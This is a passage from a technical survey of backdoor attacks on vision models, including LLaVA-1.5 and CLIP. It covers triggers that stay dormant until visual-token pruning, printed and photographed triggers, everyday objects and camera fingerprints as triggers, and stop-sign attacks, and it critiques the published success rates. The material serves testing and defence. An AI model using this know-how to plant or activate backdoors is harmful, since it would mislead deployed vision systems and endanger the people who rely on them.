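Some deployed VLMs discard most of their visual tokens to run faster, and NVIDIA, Intel and Tencent all offer this feature in their software. The models discard the tokens after the encoder has run, so no test on the image file will reproduce the effect. In November 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured how discarding tokens affects six ordinary backdoor attacks, using seven methods that each kept 64 of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens.

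Attack success depended heavily on which tokens were dropped. With FastV, which drops tokens that receive little attention, every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. With DivPrune, which keeps a varied selection, TrojVLM's success rate fell from 99.7% to 39.5% on COCO, and ISSBA's fell from 98.1% to 14.7% on VQAv2. The BadNets patch's success rate stayed above 95% throughout. Dropping tokens also lowered ordinary caption scores, typically from about 139 to between 113 and 124.

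They also showed that an attacker can build a backdoor that stays inactive until the system drops tokens. The trigger worked on less than 1% of images with all the tokens present, but on at least 93% when any of the token-dropping methods cut them to 64. They explain that these methods tend to keep the trigger and discard the background, so the trigger makes up a larger share of what the language model receives. A safety test with all the tokens present would miss such a backdoor, so the tester needs to use the same token-dropping method and number of tokens as the deployed system.

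## Carrying a digital trigger through printing and a camera

Every transformation described so far acts on an image file. An attacker who can't supply a file may still print the trigger, or show it on a screen, for the system's camera to record. Testers imitate this with a print-and-capture test, in which they print or display a digital trigger, photograph it and give the photograph to the model. Triggers that work almost perfectly in files often fail this test.

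### What a printer and a camera add

Printers mix most colours from four inks, so they can't reproduce the brightest greens and blues that a file can contain. They make intermediate shades with tiny dots, so a faint trigger that changes each pixel by 4 brightness levels can survive only as a slight change in dot density. A screen keeps more of the colour range, but its grid of coloured elements can interfere with the camera's grid and produce false stripes, which is another case of aliasing.

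Glare reduces contrast. Suppose white paper reflects 85% of the light that falls on it and black toner 4%, a ratio of about 21 to 1. If a lamp's reflection adds 20 points to both, the ratio becomes 105 to 24, or about 4 to 1, and the black parts of the patch look grey.

Perspective changes the trigger's shape. For a flat print and a lens without distortion, a point (*x*, *y*) on the print appears in the photograph at

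$$x'=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

The eight numbers *h* depend on the camera and on how the print is turned. A tester can calculate all eight from the positions of the print's four corners and then undo the distortion. A patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears about half as wide.

Poor focus and hand movement blur the trigger, and the sensor adds random noise. In good light the noise matters less than one might expect, because averaging 240 camera pixels into one, as in the earlier phone example, reduces independent noise by a factor of √240, or about 15.

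The camera also adjusts the image according to the rest of the scene. Automatic exposure makes a sticker appear darker on a white plate than on a black one, and white balance may shift its colours. Sharpening adds fringes along the edges of a patch, and noise reduction can smooth away the detail inside it.

A digital simulation can reproduce some of these effects much better than others.

| Effect | Quality of simulation | What it tends to miss |
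| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective | Very good for a flat print | Paper that curls or wraps around an object |
| Distance and blur | Good | Focus that varies across the scene |
| Sensor noise | Good, if measured on the actual camera | What noise reduction leaves behind |
| Exposure and white balance | Good for a uniform change | Automatic reactions to other objects |
| Ink colours | Fair, with measurements of the printer | Dot patterns and variation between prints |
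| Glare | Poor | Its dependence on lamp, paper and angle |
| Camera processing | Poor | Proprietary steps that differ between phones |

### Fixed patches on prints and faces

Li and colleagues expected training on transformed images to help the trigger work in photographs too, because changing the camera's distance or angle alters the trigger's position and appearance. They printed CIFAR-10 test images with the BadNets square and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed triggered pictures unlike anything in the dataset. The model trained on flipped and shrunken images labelled every photograph in the paper as a deer, the attacker's target, while the standard backdoored model gave the true labels.

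These are examples without a success rate. They make it plausible that the training helps, but we can't tell from them how often the attack would work from a new angle or in worse light.

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, measured success rates on a model that recognises 100 people. Their main trigger was a black square 6 centimetres wide, stuck to the attacker's forehead. They trained one model on unaltered photographs of people wearing the trigger. They trained another on the same photographs after randomly varying their scale, viewing angle, rotation, brightness and noise, leaving each one unchanged half the time.

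The experiment used 20 photographs for each setting, and the attack was repeated with five target identities. The simple scenes had ideal conditions, while the complex scenes combined several difficulties. The table gives the average success rates.

| Trigger | Simple scenes, standard training | Simple scenes, varied training | Complex scenes, standard training | Complex scenes, varied training |
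| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

Testing only simple scenes would have missed nearly all of the difference between the two kinds of training. For the square on the forehead, the success rate in complex scenes ranged from 65% to 90% across the five identities. Even the highest rate, 18 out of 20 photographs, has a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%.

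The gain may also be partly a shortcut. Xue and colleagues varied only the poisoned photographs, so tilt and noise predicted the target identity as well as the square did. The clean images were frames from YouTube videos, whereas the poisoned ones were photographs taken for the attack, so differences between cameras could also have predicted the label. Photographing the same people in the complex scenes without the trigger would test for this. Xue and colleagues report the success rate and the accuracy on ordinary test images, neither of which would expose such a shortcut. Their complex scenes also combined several difficulties, so the results don't show whether angle, distance or light weakened the attack most.

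### Objects drawn into the picture

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, replaced the fixed pattern with an object, such as a red flower. An image generator drew the flower into photographs of dogs, varying its shape, size and position each time. Wang and colleagues call this a VSSC trigger, after the four adjectives describing the triggers in the title.

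They printed the resulting synthetic trigger images and photographed the prints with an iPhone 12 in natural light, from 30 to 40 centimetres away. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 classifier of 15 dog breeds, with 5% of its training data poisoned. Ordinary accuracy is the accuracy on images without the trigger.

| Attack | Attack success, files → photographed prints | Ordinary accuracy, files → photographed prints |
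| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.6% → 0% | 86.9% → 88.1% |
| Blended | 97.3% → 26.2% | 88.1% → 83.3% |
| Input-Aware | 99.7% → 0% | 86.0% → 83.3% |
| ISSBA | 99.4% → 0% | 89.1% → 81.0% |
| WaNet | 99.6% → 76.2% | 66.5% → 33.3% |
| VSSC | 95.7% → 97.6% | 89.2% → 92.9% |

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of prints, but every percentage for the photographed prints is a multiple of 1/42, so there were probably 42. VSSC's 97.6% success rate would then be 41 of 42, with a 95% interval of 88% to nearly 100%. For a dataset of food pictures, the same reasoning gives 30 prints, and VSSC succeeded on 93% of them, with a 95% interval of 79% to 98%.

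BadNets failed even though its patch was large, at 30 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. The photographs were also clear enough for the model to name the right breed in 81% of those with the patch. Training included random crops and flips, which should have prepared the model for some changes in position and size. The more likely cause is a change in the patch's appearance, such as duller blacks or softer edges, although Wang and colleagues did not test this separately.

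WaNet's 76% success rate on prints is not evidence that its trigger survived, because ordinary accuracy on the prints halved and there is no false activation rate for them. In a food test with 10% of the data poisoned, WaNet succeeded on 96.7% of triggered prints, but accuracy on trigger-free prints was 3.3%. The model was probably giving the attacker's answer for almost every photograph, perhaps because printing softens an image much as warping does.

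A tester who relied on simulation alone would have wrongly expected ISSBA to survive a real camera. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, Guo and Qian (2023) simulated physical conditions with flips, rotations and colour changes, and ISSBA still succeeded on at least 99% of their main test images with each of four networks. On one network, its success rate rose from 22% without the simulation to 99% with it, which suggests that they had also trained the model on the altered images. The simulated and camera experiments therefore differ in more than the use of a camera.

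VSSC's advantage seems to come partly from variety. In a face verification test, Wang and colleagues compared green glasses pasted from a photograph with green glasses drawn by the generator. Both triggers succeeded 91% of the time in digital images, but after printing, the success rate fell to 59% for the pasted glasses and only to 84% for the drawn ones. Two weak attacks scored between 47% and 50% both before and after printing, so a trigger with no effect may score about half on this test, and the gap between the two kinds of glasses may mean more than it seems to.

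How well a trigger survives printing also depends on the attacker's goal. On the object detector YOLOv4, a printed patch made 80% of objects disappear from the output, down from 95% in digital files, but it changed the labels of only 27%, down from 76%. On another detector, Faster R-CNN, the printed patch made no objects disappear and changed 6% of labels. SIG's coarse wave pattern still changed 76% of labels on Faster R-CNN after printing, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the rival attacks fail there.

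A print of a synthetic flower is also an easier test than a real flower. With the same poisoning rate and type of classifier as in the table, real red flowers activated the backdoor in 65 of 100 photographs, some of which came from social media. The model was trained on flowers in the generator's style, which the print preserves and a real flower lacks.

### Stickers on more than ten kinds of object

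The most demanding of these tests is in *BadCLIP++* by Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026). They attacked CLIP with a small square trigger resembling a QR code, which covered about 0.5% of each poisoned image and appeared at random positions. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs (0.3%) and aimed to make CLIP choose the label "banana" for any picture containing this trigger.

For the physical test, they printed the pattern on ordinary office equipment and stuck it on more than ten kinds of object, including apples, watermelons, cabbages, dishes, detergent and food packets. They rotated and slightly bent the stickers, partly covered some of them, and varied the angle, distance, lighting and arrangement of objects. They took the photographs with an iPhone 15 and a Mate 70, and neither edited them nor retrained the model on them. They also printed the triggers of five earlier attacks.

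| Attack | Success in files | Success in photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 97.0% | 17.9% |
| TrojVQA | 98.3% | 16.0% |
| VLTrojan | 2.7% | 0% |
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.0% |

VLTrojan hardly worked in digital files, so its zero success rate in photographs doesn't show how a camera affects its trigger. The other four rivals had high or near-perfect success in files, but this did not predict their success in photographs.

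Liang and colleagues do not report how many photographs they took. If each result is a simple share of the photographs, the 65.03% for BadCLIP++ requires at least 143, the 16.00% for TrojVQA at least 25 and the 17.86% for BadNets at least 28. At those minimum counts, the 95% intervals would be 57% to 72% for BadCLIP++, 6% to 35% for TrojVQA and 8% to 36% for BadNets. The lead of BadCLIP++ is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Photographs of the same few objects aren't independent, which widens all three intervals.

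About a third of the BadCLIP++ photographs failed to activate the backdoor. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is still sensitive to angle, lighting and partial covering, but they don't break down the failures by condition, object or phone. They say that BadNets worked much less well when the sticker was tilted or off-centre, and that BadCLIP could activate the model from some viewpoints, which seems inconsistent with its success rate of zero.

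It isn't clear why BadCLIP++ did better. Liang and colleagues credit the QR-like design, among other things. Random placement and the extra training terms that pull the model's features for triggered images close together may also have helped. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of adding components to BadCLIP step by step, but only on digital files, so any of these could explain the physical advantage.

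Two controls would make the 65% easier to interpret. The first is to test the pattern on a clean copy of CLIP, because an optimised pattern might push even an untampered model towards "banana". The second is to put ordinary QR codes on the same objects, because the pattern looks like one. Many food packets already carry QR codes, so a backdoor that responded to any QR code would often activate by accident.

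### When the camera is the trigger

A printed patch must still work after it is photographed, but a backdoor can also use traces that the camera creates. Guo and Qian trained models to give the attacker's label for any photograph taken with one particular phone, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the scene or the pixels.

The dataset contained 21,500 photographs taken with ten phones of different models. Each phone took 200 photographs of each of ten kinds of object and 150 of other things. A detector cropped each picture to its main object. Photographs from the chosen phone, a tenth of the training set, received the target label.

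On ResNet-18, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of 1,000 new photographs of the familiar objects from that phone, and on 95.1% of 150 photographs of unfamiliar ones. Across four networks, the success rates ranged from 91% to nearly 100%, and accuracy on the other nine phones' photographs was 90% to 93%. Relabelling alone was not enough to implant the backdoor in ordinary networks, which make little use of such faint traces. Guo and Qian first trained a network that emphasises fine detail, then used it to train an ordinary one, so the attack requires control of training.

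In their broad sense, a camera fingerprint includes dirt on the lens, defective pixels, the method of filling in missing colours, white balance and compression. Forensic investigators often use a narrower one, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), which arises because some sensor elements are slightly more sensitive to light than others. A simple model of the recorded image is

$$I = S\,(1+K)+N$$

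where *S* is the light from the scene, *K* is each element's fixed deviation from average sensitivity and *N* is random noise. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020) describes how investigators estimate *K*. They use a filter to separate the noise from many photographs by one camera, combine what the photographs have in common, and look for the same pattern in the photograph under investigation.

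Guo and Qian's backdoor may not depend on *K*. Their crops came from different parts of the sensor, so *K* varied between crops, while the phone's processing left similar traces in all of them. They used only one phone of each model, so their experiment can't show whether the backdoor responds to the individual phone or to any phone of that model. Testing a second phone of the same model would settle this.

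They report no test of resizing or recompression, so this is inference. *Beyond PRNU* (Manisha, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that PRNU lies in fine detail and that smoothing or JPEG compression can disturb it. Averaging should weaken it too. If sensitivity varies by 1%, a mid-grey pixel is off by about 1.3 brightness levels. Shrinking a whole phone photograph to 224 pixels means averaging blocks of roughly 13 by 13 pixels, which would reduce the error to 0.1, and rounding would erase most of that.

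A backdoor that relies on fine detail should therefore weaken when a service shrinks or recompresses the photograph more heavily than the attacker did in training, though one that relies on coarser traces might not. Manisha and colleagues trained a network to find a different device fingerprint in coarse and medium detail, and that fingerprint withstood strong JPEG compression. A colour cast would probably survive as well.

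### Changing one condition at a time

Most of these experiments either held the conditions nearly constant or varied many at once. The following procedure separates them.

1. Choose about 40 different pictures and make two versions of each, with and without the trigger. Run both through the deployed system's preparation code as files, on the backdoored model and on a clean one.
2. Print both versions at the same size on matt paper, with marks at the four corners. Record the printer and the trigger's width in centimetres.
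3. Photograph every print from straight ahead in soft, even light, with the camera on a tripod and its focus, exposure and white balance locked. Choose a distance at which the trigger is as wide at the model's input as it was in the files. This is the baseline.
4. If the trigger fails at the baseline, use the corner marks to straighten and crop the photograph to the original frame, then run it again. Recovery points to position or shape. Continued failure points to colour, contrast or lost detail.
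5. Change one condition from the table below, photograph both versions of every print, and return to the baseline before changing the next.

| Condition | Change | Likely reason for a drop in success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Move the camera back in steps | Too few pixels on the trigger |
| Angle | Turn the print 15 degrees at a time | Narrowed or slanted shape |
| Light | Dim the lamp | Lower contrast, more noise |
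| Glare | Move a lamp until its reflection crosses the trigger | Washed-out dark areas |
| Focus | Shift the focus in steps | Lost fine detail |
| Surface | Wrap the print around a can | Bending |
| Automatic settings | Unlock exposure and white balance | Reactions to the rest of the scene |
| Camera | Use another phone | Different processing, or a camera fingerprint |
| Medium | Use another printer, glossy paper or a screen | Different colours, glare or false stripes |

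6. At each setting, report the success rate and the usual controls, counting each picture once, however many photographs show it.
7. Combine the conditions that the real system will face. A trigger may tolerate a 45-degree turn up close and a long distance from straight ahead, yet have too few pixels left when both occur together.

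## Testing everyday objects as triggers for image classifiers

A tester can compare a photograph of a printed pattern with the file it was printed from, but an everyday object such as a pair of sunglasses has no original file. A model can learn the sunglasses as a trigger only from pictures that contain them, and for face recognition that normally means photographing many people wearing them. This is slow, and few research groups have done it. The main precedent is the study by Wenger and colleagues, which later researchers use for comparison.

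### Seven objects on ten faces

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports an earlier, smaller test. With real sunglasses as the trigger, the attack reached 100% success for two people after only 40 poisoned examples, while reading glasses were harder to use as triggers.

Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with no trigger and then with each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. This gave 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without a trigger.

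Wenger and colleagues used three networks already trained to recognise faces on large public collections. They replaced each network's final layer and retrained only the last two layers, a form of transfer learning. Each model had one trigger, and the attacker had to add only about 143 poisoned photographs to about 428 without a trigger for the poisoned ones to make up 25% of the training set. The researchers repeated every attack with each of the ten people as the target and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rate, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

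| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

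Models without a backdoor were 99% to 100% accurate. Their attack success rate was 10%, which suggests that the rate includes photographs of the target person. If so, the earrings' 69% success rate on VGG16 corresponds to about 66% for the other nine people.

Wenger and colleagues summarise the results as success above 90% for every trigger except the earrings, but white tape on DenseNet reached 81%.

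The earrings' 85% success rate on DenseNet is probably weaker evidence of a working trigger than their 69% on VGG16, because DenseNet's accuracy on clean photographs fell to 63% and it tended to misidentify people as the target. If every error was of this kind, the false activation rate would be about 41%. Wenger and colleagues don't report the actual figure.

Adding more poisoned photographs did not make the earrings as effective as the other six triggers. On VGG16, the attack success rates of those six rose quickly to at least 98% as the poisoning rate increased. The earrings reached only 80% at a poisoning rate of 40%, and by then the model's accuracy had fallen to 75%.

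### Why the earrings failed

Size was an unlikely explanation, because the tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well. The remaining possible explanations were the earrings' appearance and position.

Wenger and colleagues first looked at class activation maps, which serve much the same purpose as Li and colleagues' saliency maps. In the model trained on earrings, the highlighted areas were on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. This fits the idea that the model makes little use of anything outside the face, but it is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason the saliency maps were.

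In a more direct experiment, they used editing software to place the earring at different angles and distances from the centre of the face, and trained three new models for each position. The success rate fell as the earring moved outwards.

They then checked whether the same was true of other objects. They moved the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, and trained new models for each placement. The table gives the results for each object on the face, then off it.

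| Network | Trigger | Attack success, on → off face | Ordinary accuracy, on → off face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | Earrings | 99% → 69% | 100% → 91% |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98% → 72% | 100% → 93% |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99% → 81% | 100% → 90% |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98% → 58% | 85% → 88% |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99% → 88% | 100% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100% → 73% | 100% → 78% |
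| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% → 86% | 93% → 63% |
| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% → 95% | 94% → 64% |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% → 100% | 98% → 82% |

On VGG16, there is strong evidence that a trigger's position matters. The success rate for the same earrings rose from 69% to 99% when they were on the face, and two triggers that worked well on the face were mediocre off it. Wenger and colleagues say that the other networks support similar conclusions, but on DenseNet, moving sunglasses to the neck raised their success rate and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

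Their explanation for the lost accuracy also accounts for DenseNet's high success rates. The poisoned photographs show ten different faces labeled with one person's name. A model that can't use the trigger can reduce its training error only by linking some facial features in those photographs with the target. The same features appear when nobody is wearing the trigger, so the model gives clean photographs the target's name too.

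The networks had been trained on faces, and retraining changed only their last two layers, so the backdoor had to rely on whatever the earlier layers passed on. Those layers probably passed on little about ears and necks. An attacker who retrained the whole network might get earrings to work, so the experiment does not show that triggers must always be in the middle of the picture.

Other tasks may use other parts of the image. A driving model has to respond to pedestrians at the kerb, so an object near the edge of the frame could be well inside the area it uses. Each model also learned its trigger in the position where it was tested, so we can't infer from the results what happens when a model learns a bandana on the face and the attacker later wears it around the neck. That change would be the physical equivalent of moving Li and colleagues' corner patch.

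Wenger and colleagues tried one task without faces, putting a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of object, such as mugs and backpacks. Both attack success and accuracy levelled off at around 90%. But the clean pictures came from ImageNet, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The camera and surroundings may therefore have acted as a shortcut, as in Xue and colleagues' face test.

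### Blur, compression and noise

The face photographs were taken with a real camera. To imitate further damage, Wenger and colleagues blurred the test images, compressed them as JPEGs or added random noise, without changing the training images. The strongest blur used a window 40 pixels wide, 18% of the image's width. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 60, nearly a quarter of the usual 0-to-255 brightness range.

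Sunglasses and bandanas, the two largest objects, still worked as triggers when image degradation noticeably lowered accuracy on images without triggers. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success fell along with accuracy. This pattern is expected from the earlier calculations.

The tests did not measure the false activation rate on damaged images, so some of the successes may have been ordinary misidentifications. The JPEG results are also hard to apply elsewhere because the study's compression scale, from 1 (light) to 39 (heavy), doesn't match the usual quality settings.

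### Poisoning ten people out of 75

In the main experiment, the attacker poisoned photographs of everyone the model could recognise, which might be realistic for a small office but not for a large system. Wenger and colleagues therefore added the photographs of their ten volunteers to a public collection covering 65 celebrities. Poisoned photographs made up a quarter of the volunteers' data, and the target was now one of the celebrities.

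| Trigger | Attack success, 10 of 75 people poisoned |
| --- | --- |
| Sunglasses | 100% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% |
| Tattoo, outline | 97% |
| Dot stickers | 85% |
| White tape | 68% |

White tape had scored 98% on the same type of network in the main experiment. It is not clear why the tape lost so much more than the tattoos. The results for dot stickers varied widely by target, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points over five targets. None of the volunteers was the target this time, so the target's own photographs can't have inflated these rates.

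The test shows that the attacker doesn't need to poison every class. Only the volunteers had pictures with the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether people the attacker never photographed, such as the 65 celebrities, could put on the sunglasses and be classified as someone else. In a few further runs with up to 500 people, sunglasses and bandanas still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### Objects that resemble the trigger

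A physical trigger such as a bandana resembles other everyday objects, so those objects can activate the backdoor by accident. A digital pattern can avoid this problem by being unlike anything in ordinary photographs. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

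The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore glasses in the clean data. When Wenger and colleagues retrained without those three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

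The clean examples therefore determine how closely an object has to match the trigger. A loosely defined trigger is more likely to work despite a change of brand, colour or lighting, but it is also more likely to activate by accident and alert the developer to the attack. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the accidental activations but did not eliminate them.

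Trigger-free photographs of bare faces are not enough to test the bandana trigger, because its false activation rate would be very low on them but very high on photographs of people wearing hats.

### What ten posed volunteers leave open

The same ten people appear in the training and test photographs. Wenger and colleagues chose the poisoned training photographs at random and tested on the rest, so some test pictures probably came from the same session as a training picture. Most of the photographs were well-lit headshots taken from the front. In a separate test on video, filmed with a different phone in a new setting, the bandana succeeded on 95% of the faces extracted from the footage. This is some reassurance, but the study doesn't report the number of people or clips, and frames from one clip are not independent.

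Abbasi and colleagues summarise this research as showing that physical triggers are effective but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and imaging quality. Wenger and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence that placement matters, and their simulations support the claim about imaging quality. They did not report success separately for different viewpoints, distances or lighting, so their high averages could hide conditions in which a trigger usually fails.

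A poisoning rate of 25% is also very high, compared with the 0.3% needed for the QR-like stickers described earlier. An attacker can reach 25% in a dataset of a few hundred photographs, but one picture in four is then labelled with the wrong name. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* that human inspection easily catches such wrong labels, although the four automatic detectors that Wenger and colleagues tried mostly missed the attack.

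A larger dataset with less carefully posed images would settle several of these questions, but collecting it would take a long time, since even the ten-person dataset took months to make.

### Training on edited pictures

An attacker could avoid most of the photography by adding the object with editing software. Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean portraits. Models trained on these images responded to people wearing the real objects about as often as to the pasted ones.

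This was a favourable test because the pasted sunglasses were a picture of the same pair the volunteers later wore, and the two objects were the largest and most reliable in the study. It shows that the backdoor can carry over to real objects despite the editing, but not how closely the pasted object must match the real one.

Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, made the task harder by letting an image model supply the object. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier to tell apart dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, and to answer "dog" whenever it saw a tennis ball or, in other models, a book. In one version, the image model edited the trigger into existing photographs. In the other, it generated whole pictures from text. They then tested the classifiers on real scenes, photographed with seven phones and a compact camera. These are the results at a poisoning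 rate of 10%:

| Trigger | Training pictures | Success, synthetic images | Success, real photographs | Ordinary accuracy, real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis ball | Edited | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| Book | Edited | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Tennis ball | Generated | 88% | 92% | 58% |
| Book | Generated | 97% | 58% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edited triggers to how much each object varies. Tennis balls look much alike, but books differ in colour and thickness, so the books in the training pictures were less representative of the real ones.

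The success rates on real photographs are probably too high. Of the 606 photographs with a tennis ball, 164 show dogs, which an accurate classifier would call dogs anyway. The percentages only make sense if Yang and colleagues counted them as successes. If the classifier got all the dogs right, the 82% for the edited tennis ball falls to about 75% for the other four classes, and the 71% for the book falls to about 66%. These lower rates are close to the 65 out of 100 that Wang and colleagues obtained with real red flowers.

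The choice of target is also a problem, because dogs and tennis balls often appear together in photographs. Even a clean classifier might tend to predict "dog" when an image contains a ball, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often one did. The book is therefore the safer evidence, although its success rate is lower.

Results from fully generated training pictures are even harder to judge. The tennis ball trigger had its highest success rate with these pictures, perhaps because the generator tended to draw it large and in the foreground. But the classifier trained on them labeled only 58% of ordinary real photographs correctly, and without a false activation rate we can't tell how many of the rest it labeled "dog".

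### Finding triggers in existing photographs

An attacker may not need to add the trigger object to photographs, because large public collections already contain millions of pictures with more than one object. If enough photographs show a guitar next to a pair of jeans, an attacker can make jeans the trigger by relabeling those photographs and leaving the labels on guitars without jeans unchanged. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) built a search for such combinations so that researchers could study physical triggers without months of photography.

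The search treats the collection as a network. Each kind of object is a point, and a line joins two points if the objects appear together in enough pictures. A useful trigger has to appear with many different objects, so the search looks for points that are central to the network. One of the measures it uses is betweenness:

$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i\neq k}\frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here *σ_jk* is the number of shortest paths from object *j* to object *k*, and *σ_jk*(*i*) is the number of those that pass through object *i*. An object with a high score connects many others that seldom appear together.

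The next step is to choose which classes to poison. Suppose the trigger is a pencil, which appears with desks, notebooks and glasses. If desks and notebooks also appear together often, the model may learn to associate the desk, instead of the pencil, with the target label. The search looks for the largest group of classes that all appear with the trigger but rarely with each other. This group is called a maximum independent set, and finding it exactly takes too long in a large network, so the search uses an approximation.

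Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this to ImageNet and to Open Images, whose labels list all the objects in each picture. They kept only triggers with at least five usable classes, each with 200 clean pictures and 50 containing the trigger. They excluded human features such as eyes and hands, which would activate the backdoor constantly. Many candidates remained, including jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, chairs and jeans in Open Images. Chain-link fences, for instance, appeared with tigers, cougars, toucans and baseball players.

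They then trained classifiers with a poisoning rate of 20%, usually on ten classes. The table gives averages over three triggers from each collection.

| Training data | Open Images: accuracy | Open Images: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Central trigger, overlapping classes allowed | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
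| Full search | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

Excluding overlapping classes clearly improved accuracy. It also seems to have reduced attack success somewhat on ImageNet, although results there varied by about ten points between runs. With jeans from Open Images as the trigger, attack success ranged from 61% to 75% across four types of network.

These triggers are weaker than the smiley sticker, which reached 84% at the same poisoning rate. The comparison is uneven because the sticker was always the same bright yellow, while jeans may be dark, faded, torn or half out of the frame. Because these pictures were not posed, 68% may be a better guide than 98% to how well an everyday object would work as a trigger in ordinary scenes. Errors in the collections' labels could also have lowered the 68% figure. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues name label quality as one of the main limits of their method.

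It is also unclear what the models learned. Jeans in a photograph usually have a person in them, and photographs of guitars without jeans are less likely to include a person. The model could therefore have learned to respond to people, even though the search excluded human features as triggers. Testing it on pictures of guitarists in skirts or black trousers would show whether it had.

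## Testing triggers on road signs and lane detection

A camera in a moving car sees a roadside trigger from a different distance in every frame. Suppose a car travels at 54 km/h towards a stop sign with a sticky note 7.6 centimetres wide on it. With the nuScenes camera from the balloon example, the note is 2.4 pixels wide at 40 metres and 9.7 pixels wide at 10 metres, before any resizing. If the sign stands 4 metres to the side, it also moves from 127 to 508 pixels away from the centre of the picture. The car covers these 30 metres in two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second, and the light may change during that time.

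The harm depends on how long the error lasts. One wrong frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, and driving software that combines several frames may filter it out. But an error can be dangerous without lasting for the whole approach. Teaching material from eCampusOntario describes a video in which a model classified an altered stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign until the car was very close, when it was too late to stop reliably. The altered sign was an adversarial example, but a backdoor trigger with the same timing would also be dangerous, even if it failed over the last few metres.

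### A sticky note and a rotated stop sign

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues trained a detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square appeared near the bottom. They used software to add the square to the training images, scaling it to each sign but not adjusting it for the sign's angle. The attack succeeded on 90.3% of the digital test images. In a related test, the square lowered a clean detector's average accuracy only from 90% to 82%, so the square alone explains little of the effect.

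They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which is its score for that one picture rather than a success rate. With one success in one attempt, the 95% interval for the success rate is 21% to 100%.

In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the angle of the sign itself as the trigger, so they needed no sticker. As a car approaches, a sign's apparent size changes but its tilt stays nearly constant. They made the poisoned examples by rotating whole photographs of signs, starting from larger pictures so that the rotation left no black corners for the model to learn instead of the angle.

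The physical test used a real stop sign, turned to four angles and photographed outdoors 30 times at each. The table gives the attack success rates when all the poisoned examples were stop signs and the target was a speed limit of 20.

| Angle | Files, 0.01% poisoned | Photographs, 0.01% poisoned | Files, 0.05% poisoned | Photographs, 0.05% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 14.7% | 0% | 65.9% | 52.2% |
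| 30° | 62.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| 45° | 69.3% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| 90° | 64.8% | 55.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |

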